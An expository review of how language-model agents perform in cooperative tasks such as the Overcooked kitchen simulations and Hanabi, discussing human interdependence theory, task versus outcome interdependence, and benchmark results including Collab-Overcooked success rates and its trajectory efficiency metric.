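# Language-model agents in tasks that require joint action

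## Joint action, interdependence and the training of language models

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a small simulated kitchen modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. Two agents work on opposite sides of a counter that neither can cross. One can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pot and the serving area. For each soup, the first agent must pass three onions and then a dish across the counter to the second. Every soup served earns both agents the same 20 points. Researchers still use this layout, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies it as especially sensitive to who takes which role and how the two agents hand things over.

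The two agents are engaged in joint action, which means fitting their actions together to reach a result that depends on both of them. Since 2023 researchers have put language-model agents (language models connected to software that lets them act) into many such tasks, including cooking games, cooperative card games, signalling games and programming projects. The agents often coordinate badly. Yet many of them help, share and cooperate when nothing in the task forces them to, and it is not obvious why. One possible explanation comes from the study of human evolution, where some researchers hold that people came to care about their partners because they needed them to survive. Whether anything similar could be true of a language model depends on how developers make it and on what "needing a partner" means.

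### Skill, willingness and stakes

Coordination means fitting actions together successfully, which takes skill as well as willingness. Two people carrying a sofa round a bend in the stairs have to coordinate their movements, however willing they are to help each other. Prosocial behaviour is acting to benefit others, whether or not the helper gains, as when a neighbour stops to take one end of the sofa.

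Part of the skill is theory of mind, or working out what another agent knows, believes or intends. The agent on the ingredient side of the kitchen does better if it can tell that its partner is waiting for a dish, not another onion. The skill also depends on shared habits, which copies of the same agent have when they play together (self-play). Agents developed separately may not share habits when they play together (cross-play), and their performance can drop as a result. Carroll and colleagues found a similar drop when they paired an agent with a model of a human player instead of its own copy.

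How much a good score reveals about willingness to cooperate depends on the payoffs. In a pure coordination game, all players share one payoff, so none gains by letting the others down. The kitchen is such a game, and so is a two-move example that Carroll and colleagues use to explain the difficulty. In that example, an agent heads for the branch where the best joint result is worth 8, but its partner takes a wrong turn and both end up with 1, the worst result available, even though neither is selfish.

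A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mother in a foraging camp who leaves her child with campmates. The campmates would rather sleep, but if they do, the child may fall into the fire. In game theory's usual notation, each player gets R if both cooperate and P if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets S and the other gets T. The camp is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard social dilemma, because T > R and P > S. If P > S but R > T, the game is a Stag Hunt. Cooperating is then the best reply to a partner who cooperates, but it is still risky. For example, when two hunters lie in ambush for one large animal, either might wander off after smaller game.

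A high score in a pure coordination game is therefore weak evidence of prosocial behaviour. An agent built only to collect points would pass the onions too. Better evidence comes from settings where helping leaves the helper worse off, or at least no better off.

The word "interdependence" also has two meanings, which research on human work teams distinguishes. Task interdependence means that no agent can finish the task, or finish it well, without the others, as when the cook at the pot has to get onions from someone else. Outcome interdependence means that an agent's payoff rises or falls with how its partner fares, as when two salespeople split one bonus. *Evaluating Interdependence in Workgroups*, by Griffin, Somaraju and colleagues, collects survey questions about both. One is whether employees have to get information and advice from teammates to complete their work, and another is whether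 they benefit when a teammate excels.

The divided kitchen has both kinds of interdependence, so it is hard to tell which one matters. An experimenter could separate them. If only the agent at the serving side scored points, the two would still need each other to make soup, but the agent with the onions would earn nothing for helping. If each agent had a complete kitchen and the two split their total score, each could make soup alone, but its score would still depend on the other's work.

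The difference between task and outcome interdependence seems to matter in human teams. Wageman (1995), in *Interdependence and Group Effectiveness*, treated task design and reward design as separate factors at a large US corporation. Courtright, Thurgood and colleagues (2015), in *Structural interdependence in teams*, later pooled 107 samples covering 7,563 teams. Task interdependence was linked to performance mainly through how teams planned and carried out their work and how confident they were in their ability. Outcome interdependence was linked to performance mainly through personal relations and cohesion. These pooled results come from a statistical model rather than an experiment, and they may not carry over to groups of language models. But they are a reason not to assume that changing who holds the onions will have the same effect as changing who gets the points.

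### The interdependence hypothesis

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues set out what they call the interdependence hypothesis in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (*Current Anthropology*, 2012). They start from collaboration that benefits everyone involved and try to derive altruism from it, whereas most theories of human cooperation start from altruism and try to explain how it could have survived natural selection.

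Their first step is a change in how early humans got food. Chimpanzees search for food in parties, but each animal nearly always gathers and eats its own. Humans, they propose, came to depend on foraging together, perhaps first by scavenging large carcasses and later by hunting. They model this as a Stag Hunt and regard the Prisoner's Dilemma as a special case that has received too much attention. People who hogged the meat or hung back would have found fewer partners the next time, so selection favoured those who could share, communicate and keep to a joint goal.

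The second step came when groups grew larger and competed with one another. People now had to work with near-strangers from their own group, and it was harder to keep track of who could be trusted. Small-scale habits of collaboration grew into conventions, social norms and institutions that the whole group shared, and individuals came to see themselves as belonging to the group and depending on it.

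The argument for why needing a partner would favour caring about that partner begins inside the hunt. If my partner breaks his spear, helping him repair it improves my own chance of eating. The authors then extend this beyond the hunt, using a rule from the biologist Gilbert Roberts. It pays to help when

sB > C,

where B is the benefit to the partner, C is the cost to the helper, and s is the helper's stake in the partner, meaning how far the helper's own success depends on that partner's being alive, well and available. The rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with the stake in place of genetic relatedness.

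Suppose each of two players can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. If neither has a stake in the other's gains, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma: both do better if both give than if neither does, but each does better still by keeping the 1. If each player also benefits by half of whatever the other gains, giving up 1 brings back 1.5 whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears. Any stake above one third is enough. *Helping in humans and other animals* makes the same point about laboratory games, where the stated payoffs can misdescribe the real interests of two people who depend heavily on each other. Tomasello and colleagues give the example of two thieves, one who can pick locks and one who can crack safes. If stealing together is their only way to eat, neither gains by going free while the other sits in jail.

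The partner doesn't have to repay this kind of help. He only has to turn up for the next hunt, which he would want to do anyway. The paper concedes that the rule does not remove the temptation to leave the helping to somebody else. That temptation can arise in a larger team of agents, but not with two agents in a kitchen, where there is nobody else to help.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments with apes and children. Chimpanzees often worked together to pull in a board with a separate pile of food for each of them. When the food was in a single pile, the dominant animal tended to take it all, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials. Three-year-old children collaborated readily in both versions. In another comparison, children shared more equally when they had earned the rewards together than when they had worked side by side or not worked at all, while chimpanzees shared no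 differently across the three conditions. These results show that human children treat collaboration differently than other apes do, but not that foraging caused the difference, and the authors describe their evolutionary account as speculative.

In a comment published with the article, the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes objected that human infants are eager for shared activity long before they could take part in a hunt, which is hard to explain if adults evolved these abilities for foraging. She preferred Sarah Hrdy's explanation that human mothers relied on others to help raise their children and had babies closer together than other apes do. On this account, infants had to win the attention of several adults, and selection would have acted on infants directly. Tomasello and colleagues replied that traits useful to adults often begin to develop in childhood, and that shared childcare alone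 would not explain the more demanding parts of human cooperation, such as forming joint goals and switching roles.

Five years later Tomasello judged the first part of that reply "inadequate". Children have these skills many years before they would need them as foragers, so *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) combined the two accounts. In the combined account, some skills that first helped infants get care were later extended to adult life, and some that first helped adults forage came to develop earlier. The revision changes who depended on whom and when, but dependence on other people remains central to both halves.

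### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run it over a very large amount of text, much of it written by people, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a quarrel or a letter of condolence, it will tend to continue it.

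All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of the kind of answers they want. They then optimise the model against preferences or rewards. The model produces several answers, people or other models judge which are better, and training makes answers like those more likely. For some tasks, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Because developers choose different examples, judges and rules, two models with similar pretraining can behave quite differently.

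None of these stages requires a partner the way the divided kitchen does. A model can go through all of them answering questions and solving problems alone. Preference training ties the model's reward to a judge's approval, which could be called a form of dependence. But the judge and the model don't produce anything together, and the judge can approve an answer without benefiting from it.

Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that shows it the situation, stores its memory and carries out its actions. In the kitchen game, the software might describe in text where everyone stands and what is in the pot, then convert the model's reply into a move, repeating these steps until time runs out. The model's weights usually stay fixed during the game. When they do, a partner can affect the model only through the instructions, descriptions of the situation and record of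 earlier moves that it reads.

### Where interdependence could act

Interdependence could affect an agent's behaviour through the current episode, the model's own training, or the human history that produced its training text. Each possibility leads to different expectations about when the agent will help.

If the agent's help depends on the present episode, it helps because it stands to gain from its partner's success. It should therefore help more when the two share a score, less when they do not, and not at all when it no longer gains from the partner's success. Barclay and colleagues note that someone who is about to leave a group has less of a stake in its members. An experimenter can create the same situation by announcing the last round or by giving the agent everything it needs to finish alone. The agent needs to be told about the change, because if the software alters the payoffs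 without reporting it, a steady rate of helping does not show whether the agent responds to stakes.

Rewards do change a model's weights during training. If developers trained a model on many tasks in which it scored only when its partner also did well, training would favour whatever tendencies raised the joint score. These might include a general readiness to help, as well as narrow skill at those tasks. The interdependence explanation predicts that a model trained this way will also help in unrelated settings, including ones where the partner has nothing to offer. A fair test needs a comparison model that had the same amount of training on similar tasks it performed alone, since extra training of any kind could change how a model behaves.

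This is closer to what Tomasello and colleagues propose for humans than the present-episode explanation is. In their account, natural selection produced a tendency to help over many generations, so people did not have to calculate their stake each time and could help even when they had none. In experiments that let people give money to an anonymous stranger, participants give away 28% of it on average and 63% give something, according to *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*.

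Computer scientists who study how language began often let simulated agents invent signals while solving a task together. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Computational Tool for Language Evolution Research* that many theories of the origin of language hold that communication and cooperation evolved together, and that Tomasello's version gives interdependence a central place. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) distinguish agents that develop a culture among themselves from agents that enter an existing one, as children do when they learn a language and the norms that go with it.

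A language model also starts from a vast written record left by people who depended on one another. That record is full of requests, promises, thanks, apologies, instructions and complaints about people who did not do their share. Pretraining could therefore pass on the effects of interdependence to a model, even if the model itself has never needed a partner. This is an inference, since Tomasello and colleagues were writing about apes and foragers, and Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer about simulations in which agents start without a language. People have also written a great deal about betrayal and war, and a base model learns to continue those texts too, which weakens the inference. If the interdependence hypothesis turned out to be wrong about human evolution, the written record would still be full of cooperation, but that cooperation would need a different explanation.

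If this explanation is right, models should help even when neither the task nor their training involves dependence on others. Their helping should vary with the pretraining documents, and also with the developer, because post-training strengthens some of a base model's tendencies and weakens others. Comparing the same model before and after post-training can show at which stage the helping becomes reliable, though post-training could also teach a model to help in ways that depend little on what it read earlier.

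The explanations can all be true at once, and some results fit more than one of them. People help more when they feel they share a fate with someone, as *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports, and human writing reflects that. An agent that stops helping in the last round may be responding to its own payoff, or it may be reproducing what people in its training text tend to do when a relationship is about to end. Help that continues when the agent has nothing to gain is easier to interpret, because its payoff in the current episode cannot explain it.

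## Cooking together in Overcooked

The kitchen divided by a counter is one of five in Overcooked-AI, a simulation that Carroll and colleagues designed to make coordination difficult. In all five, a soup needs three onions and takes 20 time steps to cook once they are in the pot. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Carroll and colleagues scored games over 400 steps. Each soup served earns 20 points, so a score of 180 means the pair served nine.

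### Which kitchens need two cooks

Cramped Room is a small space where both cooks can reach everything. Either could make soup alone, and the main difficulty is that they bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, the cooks travel between opposite corners of a loop and can also block each other.

In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup. A cook that ignores this can still serve soup, but the pair will waste a lot of time walking. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions around to the pot or pass them across a counter in the middle, which is quicker. Carroll and colleagues describe passing as the less obvious strategy.

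The divided kitchen is called Forced Coordination, and it is the only one in which neither cook can serve a dish alone. Task interdependence is complete there, partial in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, and slight in the other two. An average score over all five kitchens is weak evidence of whether agents can work with a partner they need, since a pair could earn points in four of them without either cook helping the other.

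### Early language-model cooks

Zhang and colleagues introduced ProAgent, an early language-model agent for Overcooked, in 2023. It predicts what its partner intends to do and then plans a task that complements it. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* reports ProAgent's scores with unfamiliar AI partners. In the Cramped Room layout, it scored 171 from one of the two starting positions, slightly less than the best agent trained by reinforcement learning (175.8). In Counter Circuit, it scored 108.3, compared with 85 for the best reinforcement-learning agent.

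Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, tested several language models in all five kitchens. Their study came out in its final form in 2025, but the models in it are now several generations old. The agent they built has three parts:

- **Memory** holds the rules of the game, a text description of the current situation and a list of the agent's earlier actions.
- **Reasoning** is the language model itself, which reads the contents of memory and chooses an action, such as picking up an onion from a particular dispenser.
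- **Grounding** converts the chosen action into individual moves and filters out actions that are impossible at that moment.

The language model therefore decides what to do next but never has to find its way around the kitchen.

In the Forced Coordination kitchen, two copies of GPT-4-turbo scored 180. Carroll and colleagues had earlier used reinforcement learning to train two kinds of agent for the same kitchen. Agents that learned by playing with copies of themselves scored 151.9, and agents from population-based training, in which a group of agents learn by playing with one another, scored 169.5. GPT-4-turbo matched these agents without any training on the game, although its lead over the population-trained agents was only about as large as the uncertainty on each score. Other language models did much worse. GPT-4o scored 120, GPT-3.5-turbo 67 and Mixtral 8x7B 47.

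In tests by Agashe and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo outscored the trained agents in Asymmetric Advantages, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. In Cramped Room, however, it scored 173 against 217 for the population-trained agents, and in Coordination Ring it scored 140 against 191 for the self-play agents. These results do not quite support the paper's conclusion that GPT-4-turbo matched or outperformed the trained agents in all the layouts. Cooks get in each other's way most easily in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. GPT-4-turbo may have done worse there because it chose whole tasks and left the movement to other software, though the study does not test this explanation.

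Agashe and colleagues also paired GPT-4-turbo with unfamiliar partners called "human proxies", simple models that Carroll and colleagues had trained to imitate recorded human play. In Forced Coordination, GPT-4-turbo scored 120 from one side of the counter and 80 from the other. An agent that had trained with a similar imitation of a human scored 59 and 77. GPT-4-turbo was the better partner, but it lost a third to more than half of the score it had reached with a copy of itself. Some of that loss must be due to the proxies, which Carroll and colleagues found were weaker than average human players in this kitchen and in Counter Circuit. The comparison also rests on little data, because Agashe and colleagues ran only one GPT-4-turbo game from each side to limit cost.

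They then wrote 198 multiple-choice questions about situations in Overcooked and three other cooperative games. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game, but fewer than 40% of those that asked for the best next action. Across the four models that played the games, success at Overcooked correlated strongly with understanding the state of the game and less strongly with theory of mind. Four models are too few to establish much, but the pattern makes sense because everything in the kitchen is visible, so a cook can often choose well by looking at the pot, without working out what its partner knows. In Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, the same agents did far worse than trained agents.

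### Collab-Overcooked

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Collab-Overcooked* that a single agent could do the whole job in many supposedly collaborative tests. One of their examples was CuisineWorld, a 2023 cooking game from Gong and colleagues in which a language model can schedule the work of several cooks. Many of its 39 tasks need only one cook, and its collaboration score depends on the final results, which do not show whether the cooks helped each other.

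Sun and colleagues started from Forced Coordination and made the two cooks, Alice and Bob, depend on each other in two ways. First, the cooks have different equipment and share only a counter. Alice has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender, while Bob has a pot, an oven and the place where finished orders go. Second, only one of them knows the recipe, so they have to talk. When one cook wants something from the other, it writes a request that lists the exact actions, such as picking up an apple and putting it on the counter.

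For baked pumpkin soup, a level 3 task, Alice has to fetch a pumpkin, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the slices and place them on the counter, then put a clean dish there too. Bob bakes the slices, moves them to the pot, cooks them, fills the dish and delivers it. There are 30 tasks, five at each of six levels, and the levels differ in how many collaborative actions the dish requires. Tasks at the same level follow the same steps with different ingredients.

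Sun and colleagues tested ten models, pairing each with a copy of itself. Each pair attempted each task ten times, with a time limit 1.5 times as long as the best possible solution would take. The table gives success rates for four of the models, based on 50 attempts per level.

| Level | Minimum collaborative actions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 88% | 78% | 70% |
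| 2 | 5 | 86% | 76% | 64% | 2% |
| 3 | 7 | 68% | 56% | 14% | 0% |
| 4 | 9 | 34% | 22% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 12 | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 17 | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Five pairs of people also took part. Each pair played two random tasks from every level, with the same information as the models in a more readable form. Their performance was near perfect at every level. Although they played only ten games per level, the gap between people and models at levels 5 and 6 is far too large to be due to chance. The human results also show that two partners could complete the hard tasks while relying on messages and a shared counter.

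Some decline is inevitable because longer tasks give agents more chances to make a mistake, but a rough calculation suggests that the agents also became less reliable per action as the tasks grew longer. GPT-4o finished 94% of the level 1 tasks, which need two collaborative actions, and this corresponds to about 97% reliability per action. At that rate, it would have finished about 59% of the level 6 tasks, which need 17 collaborative actions, but it finished only 4%. The calculation ignores the other actions in each recipe and the chance to correct mistakes.

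### Scoring each cook's contribution

A success rate does not show which cook went wrong, or when. Sun and colleagues wrote out the best sequence of actions for each cook in each task, and more than one sequence where the order could vary. Their Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES) compares what a cook did with the closest of these references:

TES = (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n),

where m is the number of actions in the reference, n is the number the cook took, and D is the number of reference actions it completed in order. The constant β, which they set to 0.95, determines how much wasted actions count.

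Suppose the reference has 6 actions. A cook takes 8 actions and completes the first 5 in the reference, in the right order. Since 0.95² is 0.9025, the score is

(1.9025 × 5) / (6 + 0.9025 × 8) = 9.51 / 13.22 ≈ 0.72.

If the cook had taken only the 5 useful actions, it would have scored about 0.90. A perfect score of 1 requires all 6 actions and no others.

The count D stops at the first reference action the cook misses. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a cook should pick up tofu, put it on the board, chop it, pick up the pieces and place them on the counter. After chopping the tofu, the cook instead picks up an egg and puts that on the counter. Ordinary sequence matching would count the last action as correct and give a score of 0.8, even though the wrong food is on the counter. TES counts only the first three actions and gives 0.6. This strictness suits recipes, where later steps usually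 depend on earlier ones, but TES relies on the researchers having listed every good way of making the dish.

TES can also be used to judge individual requests and responses, because an action that raises a cook's TES has moved the task forward. In the example with 6 reference actions, the fifth useful action might raise the score from 0.62 to 0.72, and another useless action after it would lower the score to 0.67. The initiating score is the share of necessary collaborations in which one cook requested actions that would advance its partner's part of the task. The responding score is the share in which the partner's response advanced that part.

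Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to requests than at initiating them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong ability to follow instructions, which is plausible because post-training gives models a lot of practice at doing what they are asked. But initiating also takes more work. The cook who makes a request has to read the recipe, notice what it cannot do itself and work out what its partner should do next, while the partner receives a list of actions and can often simply carry them out. A model could therefore score higher at responding even if it had no particular tendency to help.

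The open models in the study were all instruction-tuned, so the scores cannot show whether post-training produced the difference. Because Alice and Bob succeed or fail together, good responses are weak evidence of prosocial behaviour, as in any pure coordination game.

### Losing track of the recipe

To find out why performance declined, Sun and colleagues took situations from level 3 games and tested four models on five successive actions that Alice has to perform. She must pick up an ingredient, put it on the board or in the blender, process it, pick up the result and put it on the counter. All four models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B made mistakes on later actions, they often requested an action too early or one that belonged to an earlier stage.

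One possible reason was that the recipes lacked detail. A recipe's first line, such as "Cut a pumpkin into slices", covers all five of Alice's actions. Sun and colleagues rewrote the recipes with one action on each line. The models improved but still did worse on later actions than on earlier ones.

The researchers then reordered the lines so that the action they were testing came first. For example, if Alice already had the ingredient and needed to put it on the board, that instruction moved to the top and the instruction to pick it up moved to fifth place. With the new order, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did much better on the later actions, and most of the decline disappeared.

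This is good evidence that much of the trouble was in tracking a long task. Only the position of a line had changed, while the partner and the required action stayed the same. If the models had been generally bad at asking for help, moving the line should not have mattered so much. However, the recovery does not mean that the models had learned to keep track, because a model that always requested the first line of the recipe would do well in this test without looking at the kitchen. Sun and colleagues suggest that pretraining biases models towards the beginning of a sequence, but their experiments show only that position matters.

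Tracking and collaboration are also hard to separate here, because half of the steps belong to the partner and an agent has to know which of them are done to know where it is in the recipe. It would be useful to test a single agent with both halves of the kitchen and the same 30 recipes. If it also failed at level 6, the main obstacle would be the length of the task. If it succeeded, the difficulty would be working through a partner.

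### Newer models in changed kitchens

The strongest models of 2026 do not appear to have any published scores on Sun and colleagues' original 30 tasks, so GPT-4o's 4% at level 6 is weak evidence of what current models can do. Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 use newer models or methods in related kitchen environments and help distinguish between the possible causes of failure.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) kept the six levels of difficulty but let both cooks use every station and see the recipe. The cooks could not send messages. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer open model, agents that simply reasoned about the scene and took the most useful action delivered an average of 4.9 dishes per 50-step game at level 1 and 1.1 at level 6. Longer recipes leave time for fewer dishes, so this drop is not the same as GPT-4o's collapse. Yuan and colleagues changed the model,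 the time limit and the kitchen together, so their result does not show which change helped most.

The two cooks still had to coordinate in an open kitchen. Because they ran on the same model, they tended to choose the same station, and neither prepared the ingredients that station needed. Yuan and colleagues added a reasoning step in which each cook uses its role (Chef or Assistant) and the state of the kitchen to work out how the pair should divide the work. With this step, average output across the six levels rose from 2.4 dishes to 3.7, compared with 3.1 for ProAgent's method of predicting the partner. Predicting an identical partner's actions is not enough when both agents then react to their predictions in the same way.

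*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) had one model control both cooks. The model chose each cook's next action separately, mostly from pictures of the kitchen. The paper tested five models in 20 kitchens, three of which required the cooks to pass things to each other. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders. A scripted program completed 21%, even though it knew where everything was. Giving the cooks a shared notebook to record information did not reliably help.

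*DuoCook* involved no independent partner with unfamiliar habits, yet most orders remained unfinished. That fits the view that scheduling and tracking are hard in themselves. However, the models also had to find the right places in an image and ran at low reasoning effort, both of which could also have contributed to the failures.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) points to a separate weakness, in working out what a partner can do. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 through ProAgent in a kitchen with a divider that neither cook could cross. Each salad needed one chopped ingredient from each side, and the cooks could not talk. GPT-6.1 succeeded every time with partners that always made the same recipe, but 89% of the time with partners that could make any of three recipes and adapted to what it did. In both cases, the agents could settle on a recipe if one followed the other's lead.

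The researchers then used a kitchen with six recipes and partners that could each make only two of them. GPT-6.1 had to infer from a partner's behaviour which two recipes it could make, and its success rate fell to 33%. A third of the time, an agent that chose a recipe at random would pick one its partner could make. GPT-6.1's success rate rose with experience of the same partner, from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth. An agent that Biswas and colleagues had trained for this kitchen reached 77%.

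This drop came when GPT-6.1 had to find out about its partner and adjust its own choice. Losing track of a long recipe is unlikely to explain it, because the recipes were short and GPT-6.1 made them every time when a fixed partner's choice was clear, even in the larger kitchen with six recipes. The result therefore shows a weakness in joint action that better recipe tracking would not fix.

*ReCollab* (2025) found a related problem when language models had to identify a teammate's type in three Overcooked kitchens. A language model with only a written guide to the types did poorly, while logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did surprisingly well. The language model became much more reliable when it could also retrieve relevant examples of earlier behaviour. Language models may therefore sometimes misunderstand a partner because they have too little evidence to compare its behaviour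 with.

An agent can correctly identify what its partner is doing but continue with a plan that no longer fits. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) call this a "belief-action gap" in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. For example, an agent might go to fetch a dish while its partner brings onions. If the partner then switches to fetching a dish too, the agent may recognise this and still finish its own trip.

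The method keeps a probability for each task the partner might be doing. To update them, it multiplies each probability by how likely the partner's recent moves would be under that task, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before each update, it checks how likely the new moves are under its previous best guess. If they are very unlikely and that guess had been stable and confident, the agent stops what it is doing and replans. In two Overcooked layouts with unfamiliar partners, the method narrowed the belief-action gap. Simpler rules for when to replan could reach similar scores, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game.

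Another approach spends more computation on looking ahead. *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to predict the partner's next action and another to predict how the kitchen will change. For each available action, the agent simulates ten continuations of the game, then chooses the action with the best simulated result. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it scored 108 from one side of Forced Coordination and 54 from the other when paired with human proxies. These results are not far below the 120 and 80 that GPT-4-turbo scored in the earlier study.

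In Forced Coordination, the small model predicted the proxy's next action correctly about half the time, compared with 18% for random guesses. When Jing and colleagues replaced its predictions with random ones, the agent's scores fell substantially across the five kitchens, so even a rough model of the partner was useful. In Collab-Overcooked, Qwen2.5-7B completed only 8% of the level 1 tasks and none at higher levels. Those tasks also required conversation and longer recipes, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they show how much a model's apparent ability to work with a partner depends on the task and the software around it.

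## Playing Hanabi with hidden cards

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five people. Unlike cooks in Overcooked, who can see the whole kitchen, Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. To choose well, a player has to work out what the others know and why they acted as they did. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI for this reason.

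The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Play a card. If it is not the next card its stack needs, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which earns the team a hint token.
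- Give a hint, which costs a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points to every card of that kind in one partner's hand.

The team starts with eight tokens, the most it can hold. The game ends when the team completes all the stacks or loses its third life. If the deck runs out, everyone gets one last turn before the game ends.

### Reading a hint

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, and fewer with more players. Identifying a card fully usually takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its rank, and the team wants to play 25 cards. One hint can point to several cards, but there are still too few hints for players to rely on literal content alone.

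One of their examples has three players, called Ann, Ben and Cara here. The red stack is empty, and the yellow stack already has its 1. Ben holds a red 1, which the team can use, and a yellow 1, which it can't. If Ann points out his 1s, he will know that he has two of them but not which one to play, so she points out his red card instead.

Taken literally, this hint means only that the card is red and Ben's other cards are not. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if he can see no other red cards, there is a 30% chance that he can play it. But Ben can also consider why Ann chose this hint. She could see his card and knew that the red stack needed a 1. Cara was holding a playable blue 1, so Ann passed up a good hint to give Ben this one. She would have had little reason to do that for a red 3 or 4. Ben should conclude that he has a red 1 and play it. He might also guess that Ann named the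 colour because he has another 1 that is useless.

This works only if Ann expects Ben to reason this way. Players also give hints to protect a valuable card, such as a 5, that a partner might otherwise discard. If Ann meant "keep this" but Ben understood "play this", the team would lose a life.

Experienced players take the reasoning further in a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Cara that she has a 2, when the white 2 is the only playable 2. Cara will assume hers is the white 2. Ben, whose turn comes before Cara's, can see that her card is the red 2 and that playing it would be a mistake. The hint makes sense only if Ben has the red 1, probably as his newest card, and Ann expects him to play it. If he does, Cara can then play her 2, and the team gets two cards onto the stacks with one hint token.

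Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people gain from this kind of inference. They took 9,017 plays from 425 online games between people and calculated each play's chance of failing, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. On that information, 31.4% of the plays should have failed, but only 5.3% did. If the players had always chosen the card that was safest on the literal information, 15.6% of their plays would have failed. These players probably use conventions more than most people do, because the website's community publishes a system of them.

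### Early results

Agashe and colleagues also tested the four models from the kitchen tasks in two-player Hanabi. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 points and GPT-4o averaged 8.3, while GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral 8x7B barely scored. Three kinds of agent that other researchers had trained specifically for Hanabi all averaged about 24.

GPT-4-turbo needed a lot of help to score 13.3. The software listed what each card could still be and which card each stack needed next, because the models often miscounted. Before each move, the model interpreted its partner's last action in a separate step. After choosing a move, it checked that the move was legal and would not end the game. Without the interpretation step, it scored 10.3. Without either step, it scored 4.3 and lost all three lives in every game. The check therefore added about twice as many points as the interpretation step.

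The paper's 198 multiple-choice questions cover 66 situations, 28 of them in Hanabi. Each situation has one question about the state of the game, one about the partner's mind and one about the best next action. In one Hanabi question about the partner's mind, all the stacks are empty and Bob has a red 3, a white 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a blue 4. The model has to choose the hint that will get him to play a card. The best hint is to point out his 1, because any 1 is playable. A hint of "white" would also point to his 4, which can't be played yet.

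GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did well on the theory-of-mind questions, but some of these were easier than that label suggests. In one example, the model has to state what it can infer from its partner's last action, but it already has the information that it holds the white 5 and that the white stack needs a 5, so it could answer correctly without considering the partner. Among the four models, success at Hanabi was more closely linked to theory of mind than success at Overcooked was.

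### Seventeen models and three prompts

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger evaluation. It tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with a separate copy of the same model in each seat. Some were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. For each prompt, every model played the same ten deals at each team size.

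The researchers wrote three prompts, named after characters from Sherlock Holmes. Watson, the minimal prompt, describes the visible hands, the discards, the tokens and what each player has learned directly from hints. Sherlock adds a list of what each card could still be, which the game software works out from past hints. For example, if a player with two cards learns that the second is red, Watson includes that fact, while Sherlock also includes the fact that the first is not red. Sherlock also gives strategy advice and instructs the model to calculate probabilities before moving.

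The Mycroft setup doesn't give the model any deductions. The model is told only what hints directly reveal about its own cards, and it has to work out what the other players know. It records its conclusions and sees them again on its next turn, along with its previous move and the reasons for it. This setup is closest to how people play, since they also have to work out the possibilities themselves.

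The reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points and the other models fewer than 10, even with the minimal prompt. The best reasoning models, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18. With the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games, the highest scores at those team sizes.

Experienced people score about 18 to 23, according to Ramesh and colleagues. They also collected records of 80,699 human games from the hobby website BoardGameGeek, and about three quarters of those games had higher scores than the best language models. People who log their games there are probably keener than the average player, so this is a fairly demanding comparison. The best specialised agents that search ahead during play score more than 23 when playing with copies of themselves. R3D2, an agent designed to handle different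 team sizes, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five.

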